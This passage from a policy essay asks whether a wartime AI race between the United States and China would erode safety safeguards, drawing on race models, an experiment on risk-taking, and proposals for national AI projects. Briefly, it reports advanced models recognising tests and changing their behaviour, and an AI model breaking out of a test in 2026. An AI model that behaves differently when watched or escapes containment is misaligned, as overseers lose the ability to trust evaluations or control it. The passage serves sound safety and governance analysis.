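| μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A higher μ means capability matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. More enmity usually makes the race more dangerous and never makes it safer. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

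A war would probably raise enmity, possibly above 1, the point beyond which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues leave that case out. Wartime secrecy would also leave each side knowing less about the other, which reduces the danger in the model. I would not rely on this, because teams in the model are unbiased when they lack information, whereas intelligence officers in a war have reasons to assume the worst about the enemy.

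The model also assumes that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, that safety always slows a team down, that every team judges the danger correctly, and that teams cannot make binding agreements with each other. The first two assumptions correspond to steps two and three of the argument.

### Whether a better model would prevent defeat

Defeat in a great-power war could mean losing influence over a disputed island or losing national independence, and D would be far larger in the second case. Nuclear weapons make the loss of independence less likely, because a country facing conquest could retaliate.

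Some writers think advanced AI could remove that protection, for example by finding an enemy's missile submarines. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt this because a country seeking to dominate a nuclear power would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system's attempts. They also note a common objection to forecasts of very rapid change, that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. A model that arrives three months early may therefore reach the troops much less than three months early, which would make d smaller.

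Patell and Guest point out, however, that fear of a decisive American advantage could push other governments into reckless AI development even if no such advantage is possible. They suggest that the United States could reduce this fear by committing not to threaten its rivals' survival. If China's leaders believed the promise, they would be less afraid of losing the AI race and have less reason to gamble. But it is hard to make such a promise credible even in peacetime, because a country's intentions can change once it has overwhelming power, and it would be harder still while the two countries were fighting.

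### Whether safeguards cost speed

Rendall and colleagues state that developing advanced AI is faster and easier without regard for safety. Abiri disputes the more general claim that removing rules speeds up innovation, which he calls the "low drag" assumption. He reports that companies say well-designed governance streamlines their work, and that clear rules reduce the uncertainty that deters investors. He also cites research on environmental regulation, which generally finds that the rules have small effects on competitiveness and prompt some new inventions.

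That evidence is about industries adapting over years. A general facing an offensive next month would not care that a testing rule improves investment over a decade. Abiri's argument that technological leads disappear within months is also weaker in wartime, because a lead of a few months could be enough if the decisive battle happened during it.

Still, safeguards differ in how much time they take. Protecting a model's weights may slow researchers down, but it also keeps the enemy from getting the model, so it can preserve a lead. Monitoring mostly uses computing power, whereas holding back a finished model until its tests are complete delays its release. The munitions output data from the First World War showed that limiting working hours could leave production intact or even raise it, but learning this required measuring output. A government that treated every safeguard as a delay would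 probably drop some that were helping it.

### The case that weaker safety harms security

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, dispute the second step of the argument on different grounds, arguing that a model deployed under weak safety standards can weaken a country's armed forces. Military use exposes those forces to new attacks, because commercial and military versions of a model share suppliers, data and components that an enemy could tamper with. Unreliable answers can also lead to mistakes in strategy or targeting. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer as saying that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operations.

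In the threshold, d then has two parts. If g is the reduction in the chance of defeat that comes from having the model sooner, and f is the increase that comes from its failures and weaknesses,

d = g − f

When f is larger than g, skipping the safeguard makes defeat more likely, and a leader who cared only about winning would keep it.

Khlaaf and West also object to how AI companies test their models. Engineers normally show that a system is safe enough for one task in one setting, as aviation regulators do when they approve a particular aircraft design. AI companies tend to measure general capabilities, which gives little evidence of whether a model is fit to choose targets. Khlaaf and West also think elected bodies should decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the companies now largely make themselves.

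As a precedent, they cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a target a thousand times lower. So rivalry didn't stop the United States from setting numerical limits on nuclear risk. But those limits were for generating electricity, and the arms race was about weapons. At Hanford, which made plutonium for bombs, the government allowed the iodine releases and kept them secret.

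Their argument is stronger for uses in which one wrong answer does immediate harm than for those in which people can check a model's work before relying on it. If a model proposes a hundred ways into an enemy network and ninety fail, the ten that work may still be valuable. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In work like this, g could easily exceed f.

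### Everyday failures and rare ones

Armies have a strong interest in reliable equipment, and engineers rate reliability using standard "safety integrity levels", which Khlaaf and West reproduce. At the lowest level, a safety function has a 1 to 10 percent chance of failing when needed, and at the highest the chance is between 0.001 and 0.01 percent.

Testers can check whether a system's failure rate is below a set limit by running repeated trials. They need about 3/p independent trials with no failures to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p. A limit of 0.01 percent therefore takes about 30,000 trials, which a military laboratory could run on a model that sorts satellite images.

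The method does not work for loss of control because it relies on the system behaving in the field as it did in the test. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. Good behavior in 30,000 tests that a model could recognize would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to escape. The acceptable failure rate would also have to be far lower than for ordinary equipment, since one failure could be irreversible.

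Khlaaf and West's advice would not close this gap, because they consider claims about models undermining their own safeguards too speculative and too hard to verify for safety engineering. An army that followed their advice completely would have more dependable tools but might never test for loss of control.

A commander wants to be able to monitor a system and shut it down whether it has a software fault or is pursuing its own aims. Small incidents can warn officials about larger ones. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, for example, the company paused some of its training. But without such a warning, military reliability tests would probably not reveal that a model was pursuing its own aims.

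### How people behave when they are behind

The threshold describes a leader who weighs probabilities. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people decide this way. Volunteers played in pairs and chose each round between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each additional round had a one in five chance of being the last.

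There was no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although the researchers had predicted that people facing a higher maximum risk would play more safely. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of playing Unsafe next by about 80 percent. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically fragile.

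These patterns come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The volunteers also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm both sides. Still, if leaders behave at all similarly, a report that the enemy has dropped its safeguards could influence them more than their own scientists' estimate of the danger.

Leaders may also get the estimate wrong. Rendall and colleagues think officials with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Such officials would see less to gain from winning the race, but also little danger in an untested model. In a war, as at Silvertown, the output would be visible every day, while the danger might not be. I therefore think the fourth step is likely to hold for safeguards against loss of control, although the threshold alone doesn't establish it.

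### Whether war would bring state control

So far the company and the government have been separate, but several writers expect the government to take much more control of AI development, and some expect a crisis to trigger this. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every technology with both civilian and military uses that materially changed the balance of power, and that they will do the same with AI.

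In *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI laboratory employee, predicted some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) by 2027 or 2028. The Cairo Review predicts a more gradual process, in which companies stay private but accept reporting duties, then government conditions on training and release, then classified work and government priority over their computing power. It describes outright seizure as a last resort that a major military crisis could bring about. China's government would have less need to seize companies because it can already steer them through licensing, procurement and access to computing power. Even in a war over Taiwan, it would probably tighten those controls first.

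Aschenbrenner thinks a government project would be safer than competing startups. He argues that companies that fear one another may all rush, while a single project could use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems and could protect its weights better. The race model partly supports him. With enmity of 1, μ of 2 and no information, the chance of disaster is 60 percent for five teams and zero for two. But the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity. American companies presumably mind losing to one another much less than losing to China, so merging them would end the milder race and leave the one with China.

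A single national AI project might also intensify the race with China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that China would probably respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights. Slowing down at the critical moment could become politically harder if the government had justified the project as a way to beat China. Competing companies also have some incentive to expose one another's failures and advertise their own safety, which a single project would lack. Forethought calls the overall effect very unclear but leans against centralization, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a national project could provoke an arms race, but notes that a later halt would be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate.

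Aschenbrenner gives an example of the kind of decision in dispute. Safety measurements are ambiguous and the scientists want to delay the next training run by three months, but new intelligence shows that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle this well. In a private company, someone outside the military command could at least refuse to go ahead. In a government project at war, the officials who would answer for a defeat would also decide whether to postpone the tests, much as the ministry that needed TNT decided whether Silvertown was safe enough.

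Governments sometimes choose caution over speed. In 2026 the American government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's Mythos, after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. But the government was worried about what outsiders could do with the model, and it would have less reason to restrict its own use of such a model during a war.

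The design of a national AI project could change how much risk a country at war accepts. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. She proposes a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to block new training runs, and an emergency pause that either staff or leaders could trigger. Staff would send warnings through a channel modeled on one for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the intelligence channel cut the time urgent reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a partnership among the United States, its allies and companies, on the grounds that a project with several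 decision-makers would be harder to misuse than one controlled by a single government, though it would be less secure against theft.

A wartime president could override a board that existed only by executive order, and Congress could weaken or abolish even one created by statute. A government that took over the laboratories only after the fighting began would also have to create the board, the secure data centers and the pause procedure while the armed forces were already asking for the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that security "can't be bolted on later", because essential infrastructure takes years to build.
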